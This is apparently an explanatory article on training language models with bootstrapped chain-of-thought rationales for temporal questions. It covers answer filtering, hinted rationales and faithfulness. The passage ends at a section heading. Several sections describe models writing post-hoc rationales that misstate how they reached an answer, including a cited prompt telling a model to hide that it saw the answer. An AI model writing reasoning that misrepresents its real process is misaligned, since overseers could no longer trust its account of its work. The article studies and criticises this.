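# Bootstrapped chain-of-thought rationales for temporal reasoning, and how far they show the reasoning behind an answer

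## Temporal questions, written rationales and what bootstrapping means

Chain-of-thought bootstrapping is a method for training a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Developers show a model a few questions with step-by-step answers, have it answer many more in the same style, and then train a model on the steps that ended in correct answers. The steps a model writes before its final answer are called a chain of thought, or rationale. The main application of the method to questions about time is TG-LLM, a system that Xiong, Payani and colleagues presented in *Large Language Models Can Learn Temporal Reasoning* (2024).

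Temporal questions suit bootstrapping because the method needs many questions with known answers, and a short program can compute those answers from a list of dates. The main doubt about the method is whether the written reasoning produced the answer. A model that writes "1967 minus 1942 is 25" and then answers correctly may have used that subtraction, or it may have got the answer some other way and written the subtraction because its training examples had subtractions in that place.

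### Kinds of temporal question

One short timeline can illustrate most of them. In a sample story from TG-LLM's training data, John Thompson owns a company called Pearl Network from 1942 to 1967 and is married to Sophia Parker from 1947 to 1953.

| Kind | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Which started first, the ownership or the marriage? | The ownership |
| Duration | How long did the marriage last? | 6 years |
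| Gap between events | How much time passed between the start of the ownership and the start of the marriage? | 5 years |
| Simultaneity | Did Thompson still own the company when the marriage began? | Yes |
| Date lookup | When did the marriage begin? | 1947 |
| Calendar arithmetic | A concert planned for June 1, 1943 takes place a day late, which is today. What was the date ten days ago? | May 23, 1943 |

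The concert question is adapted from one in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). Duration questions are often comparisons, such as "Did Thompson own the company for longer than the marriage lasted?" Answering this one takes two subtractions and a comparison, but only two answers are possible.

Arithmetic with dates and clock times is more complicated than arithmetic with whole years. The title of *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026), a benchmark paper on clock time, refers to one complication: on the night when clocks go forward, one minute after 1:59 a.m. is 3:00 a.m. When clocks go back in autumn, some clock times occur twice. Time zone offsets are also not always whole hours. For example, Kathmandu is five hours and 45 minutes ahead of universal time.

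*Towards Benchmarking and Improving the Temporal Reasoning Capability of Large Language Models* (Tan, Ng and Bing, 2023) sorts the questions another way, into three levels based on what a person would need to answer them. "What is the year after 2010?" requires only the rules of counting. "What team did Leo Messi play for in 2010?" requires a fact with dates attached, from memory or from a text. "What team did he play for after Barcelona?" requires several such facts in the right order. A model can answer the Messi questions correctly from memory without reasoning about time, which makes its reasoning harder to measure.

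### Prompting, fine-tuning and bootstrapping

Before 2022, people usually showed a model a new task by putting a few questions and answers in the prompt, the text a user gives the model. Wei and colleagues added the working, so each example had a question, a chain of steps and an answer. The model then wrote its own steps before answering a new question, with no change to its parameters. With eight such examples, the 540-billion-parameter model PaLM reached the best score at the time on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Models well below 100 billion parameters gained nothing, and the smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical steps.

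Wei and colleagues tested why writing steps helps by trying two variations. In one, the model wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, which gave it extra computation without any content. In the other, it wrote the steps after the answer. Both did about as well as prompting with no steps. So for those models and problems, it mattered that the steps were meaningful and came before the answer. These results concern average accuracy and don't show how the model reached any particular answer.

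Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Developers train an existing model further on examples of the output they want, until that output becomes more probable. A model fine-tuned only on questions and answers learns to answer outright, but if the examples also contain rationales, it learns to write steps first. Training on rationales is expensive because people must write thousands of good ones.

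Bootstrapping gets the rationales from a model instead:

1. People write or check a handful of worked examples.
2. A teacher model, with those examples in its prompt, writes rationales and answers for many questions whose correct answers the developers already have.
3. An answer filter discards every rationale whose final answer is wrong.
4. Developers fine-tune a student model on what remains.

The teacher and student may be the same model, but in TG-LLM the teacher is OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the student is a version of Meta's Llama 2. Suppose a question has the known answer *a\**, and the teacher writes a rationale *c* followed by an answer *â*. The filter keeps *c* if *â* = *a\**. It does not check the steps in *c*, so a rationale with false steps passes if its final answer is right.

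### Three datasets

Xiong and colleagues built a dataset called TGQA for their system. They split YAGO11k, a large database of dated facts, into small groups of connected events and replaced the names with invented ones. GPT-3.5 then wrote a story around each group, and a Python script produced the questions and answers directly from the dates. Each story therefore comes with its true timeline, a list of events with start and end times that Xiong and colleagues call a temporal graph.

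The weak point is that a story may not match its timeline. GPT-3.5 tended to leave out when events ended, which would make a duration question unanswerable from the text. The prompt therefore listed the start and end of each event as separate events. GPT-3.5 was also asked for the date of every event in each finished story, and its failures were checked by hand.

The other two datasets use real people and organisations. Chen, Wang and Wang (2021) introduced TimeQA in *A Dataset for Answering Time-Sensitive Questions*. They took facts that change over time from the database Wikidata, matched them to Wikipedia articles, and paid crowd workers to correct the result. The workers revised about 42% of the dated segments, which suggests the automatic matching was noisy. A typical question is which team LeBron James played for in 2007, where the article gives only "Cleveland Cavaliers (2003–2010)".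 The dataset has an easy version, whose questions use dates on the boundaries of a period, and a hard version, whose questions use dates inside it. Each version has about 20,000 questions. The best model of 2021 scored 46% on the hard version, and people scored 87%.

TempReason, the dataset of Tan and colleagues, is organised by their three levels. It has 400,000 training questions of pure date arithmetic, and roughly 16,000 and 13,000 for the two levels that involve events. Each fact is a five-part record (subject, relation, object, start, end). Tan and colleagues make a question by picking a time between start and end and asking for the object. The model gets the question with no supporting text, with a Wikipedia article, or with a shuffled list of the relevant facts and their dates. Only the setting with the list of facts comes close to isolating reasoning from memory and reading.

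Memory matters quite a lot in practice, according to Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) in *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time*. They studied nine temporal datasets, including TimeQA and TempReason but not TGQA, and trained six models of up to 12 billion parameters. Even when they picked training questions for their arithmetic or logical demands, the models improved most on questions that demand everyday and social knowledge. Training on hard quantitative and logical problems unrelated to time improved those two skills but did not change temporal accuracy. Another language model, GPT-4o, rated what each question demands, so the categories are somewhat uncertain. Still, the result is a good reason to use invented names, as TGQA does.

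### Where current models stand

*TimeBench* (2023) pooled ten datasets into 16 subtasks covering symbolic, commonsense and event reasoning. *Test of Time* (2024) has one part for arithmetic, such as durations and time zones, and another for relations between events. By 2025, Wei, Li and colleagues considered TimeBench's simpler tasks less of a challenge in their own benchmark paper, *TIME* (2025). On a small, hand-checked set of TIME questions built from Wikidata, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 89 out of 100 at judging which of two events lasted longer, but 46 at computing durations. This gap is consistent with a model often being able to tell which event was longer without getting the lengths right. It is only suggestive, however, because the two tasks use different questions and probably different formats.

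*LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on temporal questions drawn from Chinese statutes and court cases. When told to reply with a single letter and no working, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 correctly answered 98.2% of multiple-choice questions about the number of days between two events and 98.4% of those about the order of four events. Its scores were almost the same with reasoning mode on (98.0% and 98.2%). Reasoning mode did help Google's Gemini-3-Flash count days, raising its score from 71.8% to 98.6%.

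Legal time limits are harder. To decide whether a right or a claim has expired, the model must find the applicable rule, the event that starts the period and anything that interrupts it. GPT-5.4 scored about 60 on both tasks when answering directly and about 70 with reasoning. Gemini-3-Flash scored 77 and 83 when answering directly, but fell to 74 on both with reasoning. The tasks have only 180 and 109 questions, so small differences mean little. The difficulty seems to be the law, since both models can count days almost perfectly.

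Models have also struggled with unfamiliar calendars. In *SPAN*, Miao, Fu and Wei (2025) asked models to shift a date and convert it between the Gregorian calendar and one of five others, including the Islamic and the Hebrew. Six models averaged 34.5% accuracy. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, reached 59.3%, and GPT-4o reached 95.3% once it could write code and call a conversion tool. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the low scores come from an earlier generation. In *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models in five languages and also found that accuracy fell sharply for rarer calendar formats and in languages with little training text.

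Puzzles with several constraints also require both arithmetic and knowledge. In *Measuring Iterative Temporal Reasoning with Time Puzzles*, Wang and Dong (2026) asked for every date that fits a list of clues, some of which refer to historical events. Without tools, GPT-5 solved 55.3% of the puzzles, and 84.7% when they replaced the events with their dates. Adding detailed instructions to reason step by step lowered these figures to 47.3% and 77.7%.

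Stronger models have appeared since these tests. The most useful result for interpreting rationales is probably GPT-5.4's score of 98% with no written steps. When a model answers that reliably without a rationale, a correct answer after a rationale is weak evidence that the rationale produced it.

### Correct, sound and faithful

Take the comparison from Thompson's story: true or false, he owned Pearl Network for longer than his marriage to Sophia Parker lasted? The correct answer is "true". A model might write:

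> He owned the company from 1942 to 1967, which is 25 years. The marriage ran from 1947 to 1953, which is 6 years. 25 is more than 6, so the answer is true.

This rationale is sound: every step is true, and together they lead validly to the answer. Now suppose the model writes this instead:

> The ownership began in 1942 and the marriage in 1947. Whatever begins earlier lasts longer, so the answer is true.

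The answer is still correct, but the rationale is unsound because the rule in the middle is false. An arithmetic slip can have the same effect. A model that miscalculates the ownership as 15 years will still find it longer than the marriage. If the question had been how long the ownership lasted, the slip would have produced a wrong answer and the filter would have rejected the rationale. True-or-false questions can let such errors through. SPAN is an extreme case because the correct answer to every one of its yes-or-no questions is "yes", so a model inclined to answer "yes" would score well on them without converting any dates.

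In their 2022 paper on prompting, Wei and colleagues read the steps behind 50 correct answers to mathematical word problems and found that two had reached the right number by coincidence. They also read 50 wrong answers, and in 46% of those the steps were right except for one minor mistake. Two lucky answers in 50 is reassuring, but the answers to these problems are numbers, which are hard to get right by luck.

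A rationale is faithful if it correctly describes what caused the model to give its answer. In the sound version, with its 25 years and 6 years, the model might have picked up a habit in training of answering that the business lasted longer whenever a question compares a business with a marriage. The habit would then determine the answer, and the model would write the subtractions because rationales in its training data look like that. If someone swapped the two durations in the text before the model answered, the answer would still be "true". The original answer is correct and its rationale is sound, but the rationale is not faithful. It is post-hoc, meaning that it was written to support an answer that was already determined.

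An unsound rationale can also be faithful. If a model does go by which event began earlier, the unsound rationale above describes its reasoning accurately, and a developer would learn more from it than from a pair of subtractions the model didn't use.

A reader with the timeline can check whether an answer is correct and whether a rationale is sound. Checking whether the rationale is faithful takes an experiment on the model, such as changing the steps and seeing whether the answer follows, because two models could write the same subtractions when only one of them used them to reach its answer. In 2022, Wei and colleagues wrote that a chain of thought suggests how a model might have reached its answer, but they left open what computation produced it. Xiong and colleagues go further and say their training methods teach a model to produce "consistent and faithful" chains of thought, although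 the filter in those methods checks only whether the final answer is correct.

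## Generating rationales, with and without the answer shown

The answer filter checks only a rationale's final answer, so the quality of the steps depends on which model is the teacher and whether that model sees the correct answer while it writes. TG-LLM uses a stronger model as the teacher and hides the answer. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) instead trained a model on its own rationales and showed it the correct answer to each question it had got wrong.

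### From a story to a prompt

In TG-LLM, the student first turns the story into a temporal graph and then reasons over the graph alone, using a separate set of added parameters for each step. The teacher's rationales are training data for the second step, so they also start from a graph.

In TGQA the graph exists before the story, but the articles in TimeQA and TempReason come without one, so Xiong and colleagues had to build it. They took the relevant people, organisations and relations from the questions, using fixed rules where possible. GPT-3.5 listed the time expressions in the article, and a Python script removed invalid ones and standardised the rest. They then included both lists in a prompt asking GPT-3.5 to write a timeline. To test the timeline, they had GPT-3.5 answer the dataset's questions from it and inspected the failures by hand.

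One example shows why the inspection was necessary. GPT-3.5 was given an article about the Northern Irish politician Knox Cunningham and told to write a timeline of his positions using only ten specified dates. Its timeline includes his marriage in 1935, which is neither a position nor one of the ten dates. It also has no entries between 1954 and his death in 1976, although the question is about the position he held in 1955 and 1956.

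After trying several formats, Xiong and colleagues settled on a chronological list that puts the start and end of an event on separate lines. They then added computed facts, which they call external knowledge: the years in order, some of the gaps between them, and those gaps in order of size.

The next step is to sort the questions into categories, such as order, duration and simultaneity, and to pick a few from each at random. GPT-4 drafted rationales for these (the paper's description of the method also mentions GPT-3.5), and people checked the drafts before using them as worked examples. A new question therefore comes with an example of its own kind. One worked example compares two marriages:

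| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Timeline | Liam Mitchell's marriage to Emma Scott starts in 1916 and ends in 1918. His marriage to Maddox Reynolds starts in 1922 and ends in 1928. Births and deaths are also listed. |
| Question | True or false: the marriage to Reynolds was longer than the marriage to Scott. |
| Computed facts | Seven years in order, from 1885 to 1941; four gaps, written as subtractions, of 2, 6, 23 and 35 years; the four gaps in order of size |
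| Rationale | The two durations have to be compared. Reynolds: start 1922, end 1928, 1928 − 1922 = 6. Scott: start 1916, end 1918, 1918 − 1916 = 2. 6 is greater than 2. |
| Answer | True |

After the example, the prompt gives a new timeline, question and set of computed facts, and GPT-3.5 writes a rationale and an answer. It does this *K* times for each question to produce several rationales to choose from. TGQA has 400 training stories with about 30 questions each, or roughly 12,000 in total.

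Both subtractions in this rationale are already among the computed facts, so GPT-3.5 only has to find the right lines and copy them to imitate it. The other two gaps are distractors, such as the 35 years from Reynolds's birth to the end of the marriage. Supplying the gaps is a sensible way to prevent arithmetic slips, but it means a subtraction in a TG-LLM rationale is not evidence that the model subtracted anything.

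Sometimes the model does have to subtract. In the question after this example, a man's company runs from 2005 to 2013 and his marriage from 1970 to 2010. The computed facts include the 40 years of the marriage but leave out 2013, the last year on the timeline, just as the first set leaves out 1984, possibly because of a small error in the script. So GPT-3.5 can copy "2010 − 1970 = 40" but must work out "2013 − 2005 = 8" itself, and the two lines will look the same in the finished rationale.

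### Learning another model's account

Even if one of GPT-3.5's rationales is faithful, meaning that GPT-3.5 did find the two durations and compare them, the student model's rationales may not be. The student, a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, learns to write similar text. From the same training data, it may learn to use the steps as it writes them, or it may learn the answers and the accompanying text more or less independently.

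When a model trains on its own rationales, it starts out as the same model that wrote them. Fine-tuning then changes it, so the rationales describe the model as it was before training. Self-training of the kind STaR uses therefore reduces the mismatch between the model that wrote the rationales and the model that learned from them, but doesn't remove it.

People mostly choose a stronger teacher because it answers more questions correctly, which leaves more rationales after filtering. A model that trains itself needs some ability to begin with. Zelikman and colleagues found that GPT-2, an early and much weaker model, could not bootstrap even on addition. But a capable model may gain little from outside rationales. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 8-billion-parameter model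 Qwen3-8B scored 95.1% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, after fine-tuning on its own rationales. It scored 94.0% and 93.0% with rationales from two models of similar size in other families.

*ReflectRL* (Bi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. The model learns from its own attempts, but early in training some prompts also include a stronger model's failed attempt at the same problem and ask the model to find and fix the error. The share of these prompts falls to zero by the end of training, because the model won't have this help when it is used. On six mathematics tests, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 42.4% with this method and 37.0% with the same reinforcement learning alone. The stronger model's failed attempts helped much more than the model's own. The method also has an advantage for studying whether rationales show the reasoning behind an answer,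 because the answer in the prompt is wrong and the model can't simply argue backwards from it.

### STaR's loop

Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on addition, on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five answer options each. Their procedure was:

1. Put a few worked examples in front of every training question (ten for CommonsenseQA) and have the current model write a rationale and an answer.
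2. Keep the rationales whose answers are correct.
3. For each question the model got wrong, add the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and have the model try again. Keep the new rationale if it ends in the correct answer.
4. Delete the hints and fine-tune the original model on everything kept in steps 2 and 3.
5. Return to step 1 with the fine-tuned model, and stop when accuracy no longer rises.

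Each round of fine-tuning starts from the original GPT-J to avoid overfitting. The most recently fine-tuned model generates the rationales, so they can improve from round to round.

Without the hints, the loop resembles a policy gradient method, a type of reinforcement learning that makes rewarded outputs more probable. Let *x* be a question and *y* its known answer, and let *r̂* and *ŷ* be the rationale and answer that the model *M* writes. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the expected total reward *J* has the gradient

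> ∇J = Σᵢ E[ 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) · ∇ log p_M(r̂ᵢ, ŷᵢ | xᵢ) ]

The sum runs over the training questions, and E is an average over the outputs the model might write. The term 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it has the same effect as the answer filter. The last term is the change in parameters that would make the whole output, including the rationale, more probable. Training therefore reinforces a false step that precedes a correct answer as much as a true one.

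STaR only approximates this. It uses the model's single most probable output instead of a random sample, and takes many training steps on the same batch of rationales.

### Showing the answer

Without hints, the loop eventually stalls because the model learns nothing from the questions it keeps getting wrong, which are the ones it has the most to learn from. Zelikman and colleagues introduced step 3 for this reason and called it rationalization.

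In CommonsenseQA, the hint was a mark beside the correct option. For a question about where you put your grapes just before checking out, the hinted prompt has "CORRECT" next to "grocery cart". With the hint, the model draws its rationale from *p(r | x, y)*, the distribution given both question and answer, instead of *p(r | x)*. The hint is then removed, so the training example looks as if the model found the rationale unaided.

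Hints raised GPT-J's accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 68.8% to 72.5%. The share of training questions with a usable rationale rose from 69.7% to 86.7%. Half of that increase came from hinted rationales and half from questions the model had learned to answer without a hint, which supports the idea that hints helped it solve harder problems. The accuracy gain was larger, from 60.9% to 69.9%, in runs that left the worked examples out of the fine-tuning data.

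On GSM8K, accuracy was 10.1% without hints and 10.7% with them, a difference of about eight of the 1,319 test questions, and the run with hints had ten more rounds of training. Hinted rationales made up only 0.5% of the questions, so they could hardly have had much effect. They were more useful for addition problems, where one round of training raised GPT-J's accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1% to 32%. These scores are now of historical interest, but developers still use the technique.

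A hinted rationale is post-hoc because the model is given the answer before it writes the rationale. The rationale can still be sound, just as a person who already knows the answer to a sum can write out a correct calculation. But nothing makes the conclusion depend on the steps, and in some of GPT-J's rationales the two are only loosely connected. One question asks where the courthouse of an American town is likely to be, and the hinted answer was the centre of town. The rationale discusses capital cities, a different option, and then concludes that the courthouse is in the centre of town.

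In another experiment, Zelikman and colleagues included hints in the training data so that the model wouldn't lose the ability to use them. The model apparently learned that the answer always matches the hint. Asked where a man might be waiting for his wife to arrive from France, it argued for the airport but answered "train station", the marked option. Some of GPT-J's other hinted rationales did little more than state that the answer must have a certain property and that the marked option has it. Zelikman and colleagues thought this was closer to template-matching than to reasoning. Overall, though, they judged the hinted rationales that GPT-J wrote before fine-tuning to be about as good as its unhinted ones.

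### A temporal example

Take the company that ran from 2005 to 2013 and ask how long its owner had it. The answer is 8 years. The same timeline has the owner winning a prize in 2007. Suppose the model mistakes 2007 for the year the company began. Without a hint it writes "2013 − 2007 = 6", and the filter discards the rationale. With "8 years" in the prompt, the model needs two dates that are 8 years apart, so it might write:

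> He started the company in 2007 and gave it up in 2015. 2015 − 2007 = 8, so he had it for 8 years.

Both dates are false, but the subtraction is correct and gives the right answer, so the filter keeps the rationale. False dates would normally be unlikely to produce the right number, but a model that has seen the answer in the hint can generate dates that fit it.

A second case is harder to detect. Suppose the story never says when the company closed, a common kind of omission in GPT-3.5's stories. The model can add 8 to 2005, write that the company closed in 2013, and then present the calculation as "2013 − 2005 = 8". Each step agrees with the true timeline, so even checking the steps against it would not expose the problem. But a student model that sees only the story learns from this example to supply end dates that the text doesn't contain.

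In both cases the rationale presents the duration as the result of a subtraction, when the model started from the duration and found dates to fit. The rationale is therefore unfaithful to how the model got the answer. The student's later rationales may still be faithful, since the student answers without hints and may actually subtract. But hiding the answer does not guarantee faithfulness. Zelikman and colleagues point out that even without a hint, a model could settle on an answer immediately and then write a justification for it.

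TG-LLM hides the answer from GPT-3.5, so its rationales don't have this defect. But in some questions, its computed facts come fairly close to a hint. In the two-marriages example, the prompt already contains both durations and the fact that 2 is less than 6, so GPT-3.5 only has to match each number to a marriage.

### The argument for hints

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RAVR*, offer a mathematical defence of showing the answer. By Bayes' rule,

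> p(r | x, y) = p(r | x) · p(y | x, r) / p(y | x)

Here *p(y | x, r)* is the probability that the model gives the correct answer after writing rationale *r*, and *p(y | x)* is the average of that probability over all the rationales it might write. Rationales that make the correct answer more probable than average become more common once the answer is known.

For example, suppose a model answering a duration question finds the right dates 10% of the time. It answers correctly 90% of the time when it has the right dates and 10% of the time when it doesn't. Overall it is right 18% of the time (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1), and half of those correct answers follow a rationale with the right dates. Conditioning on the correct answer therefore raises the share of such rationales from 10% to 50%.

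But the ordinary answer filter produces the same improvement. If a model writes rationales without a hint and developers discard those with wrong answers, the remaining rationales follow the formula exactly. A prompt containing the answer only approximates it, and may do so poorly, because the model may write the way people do when they explain a known result. The formula also ranks rationales by how probable they make the answer, so a rationale that simply states the answer would rank very high.

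Showing the model the answer can reduce the number of attempts needed. A model that succeeds 18% of the time needs, on average, five or six attempts for each rationale that passes the filter. One that succeeds once in a thousand attempts needs about a thousand, and developers then have to show it the answer, find a better teacher model or drop the question.

Lin and colleagues tested this on 50 hard questions that Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, had failed in all eight attempts. When they gave it the answers, GPT-5, acting as a strict judge, rated its reasoning coherent for more than half of the questions. The prompt told Qwen3-1.7B to write as though discovering the solution for the first time and never to hint that it had seen the answer. Such text is good training material if the steps are sound, but it is designed to mislead readers about how it was produced.

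Rather than simply fine-tuning on such text, their full method rewards a hinted rationale only if it makes the answer more probable than the model's unhinted rationales do. It also keeps the hinted and unhinted styles of reasoning similar. After this training, Qwen3-1.7B scored 40.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, compared with 35.4% after training with a strong reinforcement learning method that doesn't show the model the answer.

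### What hints do to the student

Lee and colleagues ran the cleanest test of plain fine-tuning. They had Qwen3-8B write rationales for the same 935 mathematics problems in two ways. In one version the prompt contained only the problem. In the other it also contained the correct answer and a request for reasoning that reached it. They kept only rationales with correct answers and fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on each set. The scores, averaged over three training runs, were:

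| Test | Answer hidden (%) | Answer shown (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, easiest level | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| GSM8K, school problems | 95.4 | 90.5 |
| MATH-500, all levels | 95.1 | 78.9 |
| AIME 2024–2025, olympiad problems | 71.7 | 44.4 |
| MMLU, multiple-choice knowledge | 54.8 | 54.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond, multiple-choice science | 37.6 | 40.2 |

Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before any of this training. Training on its own unhinted rationales left that score about the same, while training on the hinted ones lowered it substantially, even though they all ended in the correct answer.

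In 47% of the hinted rationales, the answer appeared within the first fifth of the reasoning, compared with 27% of the unhinted ones. Lee and colleagues trained a model on only those early-answer rationales, and it scored 64.2%. When they cut the line in which each rationale first stated the answer, the score rose to 88.8%. The student also learned to state answers early, even though it was not shown the answer, and it more often failed to finish within the length limit.

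Most of the drop in the MATH-500 score came from asking the model to justify the answer, and only about a point came from letting it see the answer. When the prompt still included the answer but told the model to derive the result from scratch and state it only at the end, the score rose back to 90.7%. Two neutral wordings, which did not ask for reasoning towards the answer, raised it to 93.7% and 94.3%.

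This experiment used only problems that Qwen3-8B could solve both with and without hints, so it could not show the benefit that STaR claims for hints, which is access to problems the model can't otherwise solve. Lee and colleagues tested this separately by taking the unhinted rationales and adding hinted ones for the problems the model had failed, as STaR does. Qwen3-8B's score on MATH-500 fell from 95.2% to 91.2%, which is perhaps unsurprising because it had almost no room to improve on that test. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a weaker model with more room to improve, also did slightly worse with the added rationales (90.7% against 92.2%).

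This need not contradict the gain that Zelikman and colleagues reported for CommonsenseQA. Their model, GPT-J, was far weaker, and CommonsenseQA is multiple-choice. Lee and colleagues found no penalty in that format, and the largest penalty on problems that required long derivations.

Most temporal questions need only a short rationale. Two subtractions and a comparison are closer to the easiest level of MATH-500 than to an olympiad problem, and many TGQA questions are true-or-false. Lee and colleagues did not test temporal questions, but their results suggest that hinted rationales might reduce accuracy on them only slightly or not at all. If so, a developer could train on rationales like the one with the invented years 2007 and 2015 and not notice a problem from the scores.

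### Asking the model to hide what it knows

*Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that when a model is shown the answer, telling it not to use the answer until the end can hide its dependence on the answer and make that dependence stronger rather than weaker.

They measured how much the rationale depends on the answer in three ways. The simplest is to count how many of the answer's distinctive words appear in the rationale. The second is to measure how much the model's uncertainty about each next word drops when the answer is shown. In the company example, the model's uncertainty may be high after "from 2005 until", but if "8 years" is shown, it will give "2013" a fairly high probability. A larger average drop means the text depends more on the answer. The third is to measure how much easier the answer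 is to predict given the rationale.

Peng and colleagues applied these measures to rationales for 5,000 user questions from a public chatbot site. Telling the model to hold back the answer lowered the word overlap slightly, from 41.9 to 40.2 on their scale, but raised the steering score from 47.5 to 52.5. They compare this to people who can't stop thinking of a white bear after being told not to, but the measurements don't show that anything similar happens inside the model.

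Lee and colleagues got better results from a similarly worded instruction. Theirs also told the model to derive the answer from scratch, which may be the important part. They measured accuracy in mathematics, whereas Peng and colleagues measured steering in mostly open-ended questions. Both findings could be right. Either way, the answer's absence from the early steps is poor evidence that it didn't shape them.

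In Peng and colleagues' remedy, the model first writes an outline. Each line has a label such as "planning" or "inference" and a description without values, for instance "calculate the ratio" instead of the ratio itself. For a duration question, the outline might be "find the start, find the end, subtract". The model then fills in the outline. This method lowered the steering score to 33.3 and the word overlap to 30.3. The model can still see the answer while filling in the outline, so it could still invent dates, as in the company example.

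Other recent methods use the answer differently. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model that writes its rationale from the question alone, then gets a reward based on how probable the rationale makes the known answer. The answer therefore affects which rationales training reinforces, but the model doesn't see it while writing. By contrast, *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a pipeline that gives Qwen3-32B the medical question, answer options, reference text and correct answer. The prompt encourages the model to consider alternatives before concluding. The answer filter removed less than 5% of the rationales, but because the prompt included the answer, this is weak evidence of good reasoning.

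There is now little reason to show the model the answer to plain date arithmetic questions, because current models get nearly all of them right unaided. There is more reason to show it when the model lacks a method, as with unfamiliar calendars or legal time limits. For the calendars at least, a program can supply the correct intermediate steps as well as the answer, which would be safer than having the model make them up.

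### Temperature and worked examples

Developers also choose a sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks a less probable next word. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable one. If a model at temperature 1 writes the correct "25" with probability 90% and the incorrect "15" with probability 10%, lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the probability of "15" to about 1%.

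For each question, STaR takes the model's most probable output. Zelikman and colleagues also tried sampling at higher temperatures instead of giving hints, since more varied attempts might solve more problems. Temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 consistently produced worse models than the basic loop without hints. More rationales reached the right answer through wrong steps, and the written working gradually became meaningless. Generating ten samples also takes about ten times as long as generating one.

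That finding probably doesn't carry over to stronger models. Lee and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, and Qwen3-8B kept its accuracy when trained on the output. TG-LLM could not use temperature 0 in any case, because all *K* rationales for a question would be the same. A moderate temperature makes sense if the model is reliable at the individual steps and the developers can choose among the rationales by something besides the final answer.

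Worked examples affect the form of the rationales. Zelikman and colleagues found that keeping them in the prompt in later rounds stopped the model's style from drifting. For addition, they used ten examples for each length of number, much as TG-LLM has separate examples for each category of question. Separate examples seem right for temporal questions, because an example about durations helps little with a question about order. The drawback is that worked examples make the rationales uniform. If every duration example has a start, an end and a subtraction, the teacher will write all three whether or not it needed them, and the student will learn to do the same.

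Checking the examples by hand takes little work when there are only a few per category, but some newer methods don't use hand-checked examples. *AdapTime* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses only prompts, with no fine-tuning. The model decides for each question whether to split it into parts, rewrite the text as a timeline or review its answer. With DeepSeek-V3, this method averaged 65.1% accuracy on four sets of questions from TimeQA and TempReason, compared with 63.2% for ordinary step-by-step prompting. The gain is small, but it suggests that a strong model can decide how to approach temporal questions without a hand-checked example for each category.

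## Choosing which rationales to keep

The answer filter in TG-LLM and STaR relies on the assumption, which Zelikman and colleagues state explicitly, that rationales leading to correct answers are better than those leading to wrong ones. This is surely true on average, but a developer can't infer from it how many bad rationales remain, and there can be many when questions have only two possible answers.

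Developers still use the filter in much the same form. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) describes a pipeline that drops rationales if they are too long or contradict the known answer. The developers then searched for rationales containing keywords typical of reasoning backwards from the answer. They found about 50 in 10,000 and had people rewrite them, but a keyword search misses backwards reasoning that is worded differently.

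### How many unsound rationales pass

If 600 of 1,000 rationales for true-or-false questions are sound, all 600 reach the correct answer by definition. If half of the 400 unsound rationales also reach it, as chance would predict, a filter that keeps every rationale with a correct answer will keep 800, of which 200 (25%) are unsound.

In general, let *s* be the share of rationales that are sound and *g* the chance that an unsound one ends in the correct answer. The filter keeps all the sound ones and a fraction *g* of the rest, so

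> unsound share of kept rationales = (1 − s)g / (s + (1 − s)g)

With *s* = 0.6, the result depends heavily on the type of answer:

| Type of answer | *g* | Kept out of 1,000 | Unsound among them | Unsound share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | 0.5 | 800 | 200 | 25% |
| One of five options | 0.2 | 680 | 80 | 12% |
| A year, from about 50 plausible ones | 0.02 | 608 | 8 | 1% |

These figures depend on the known answers being right, since otherwise the filter would throw away sound rationales. They also depend on *s* being the same for every type of question, but a teacher model probably makes fewer mistakes when it looks up a date than when it compares two durations.

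The third and most doubtful assumption is that *g* equals the chance of a lucky guess. Real errors are not random. A model that always compares two durations the wrong way round will nearly always answer wrongly, so the filter will discard nearly all of its faulty rationales. More often, *g* is above chance. In CommonsenseQA, a random guess among five options is right 20% of the time, but Zelikman and colleagues note that simple heuristics, such as picking the option closest in meaning to the question, reach about 30%. With *g* = 0.3, the unsound share rises from 12% to 17%.

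Developers don't know *s*, but they do know what share of rationales passed the filter, which is enough for a rough estimate on true-or-false questions. If unsound rationales pass half the time, there is on average one unsound rationale among those kept for every one rejected. A pass rate of 90% therefore implies that about 11% of the kept rationales are unsound (10 out of 90), and a pass rate of 60% implies 67%.

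Asking the teacher for several rationales per question, as TG-LLM does, makes the problem worse for hard questions. Suppose the teacher can only guess the answer to a question and tries five times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 97% for a true-or-false question and 10% for a question about a year. So nearly every true-or-false question the teacher can't solve ends up in the training data with an unsound rationale.

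### What people found when they read the steps

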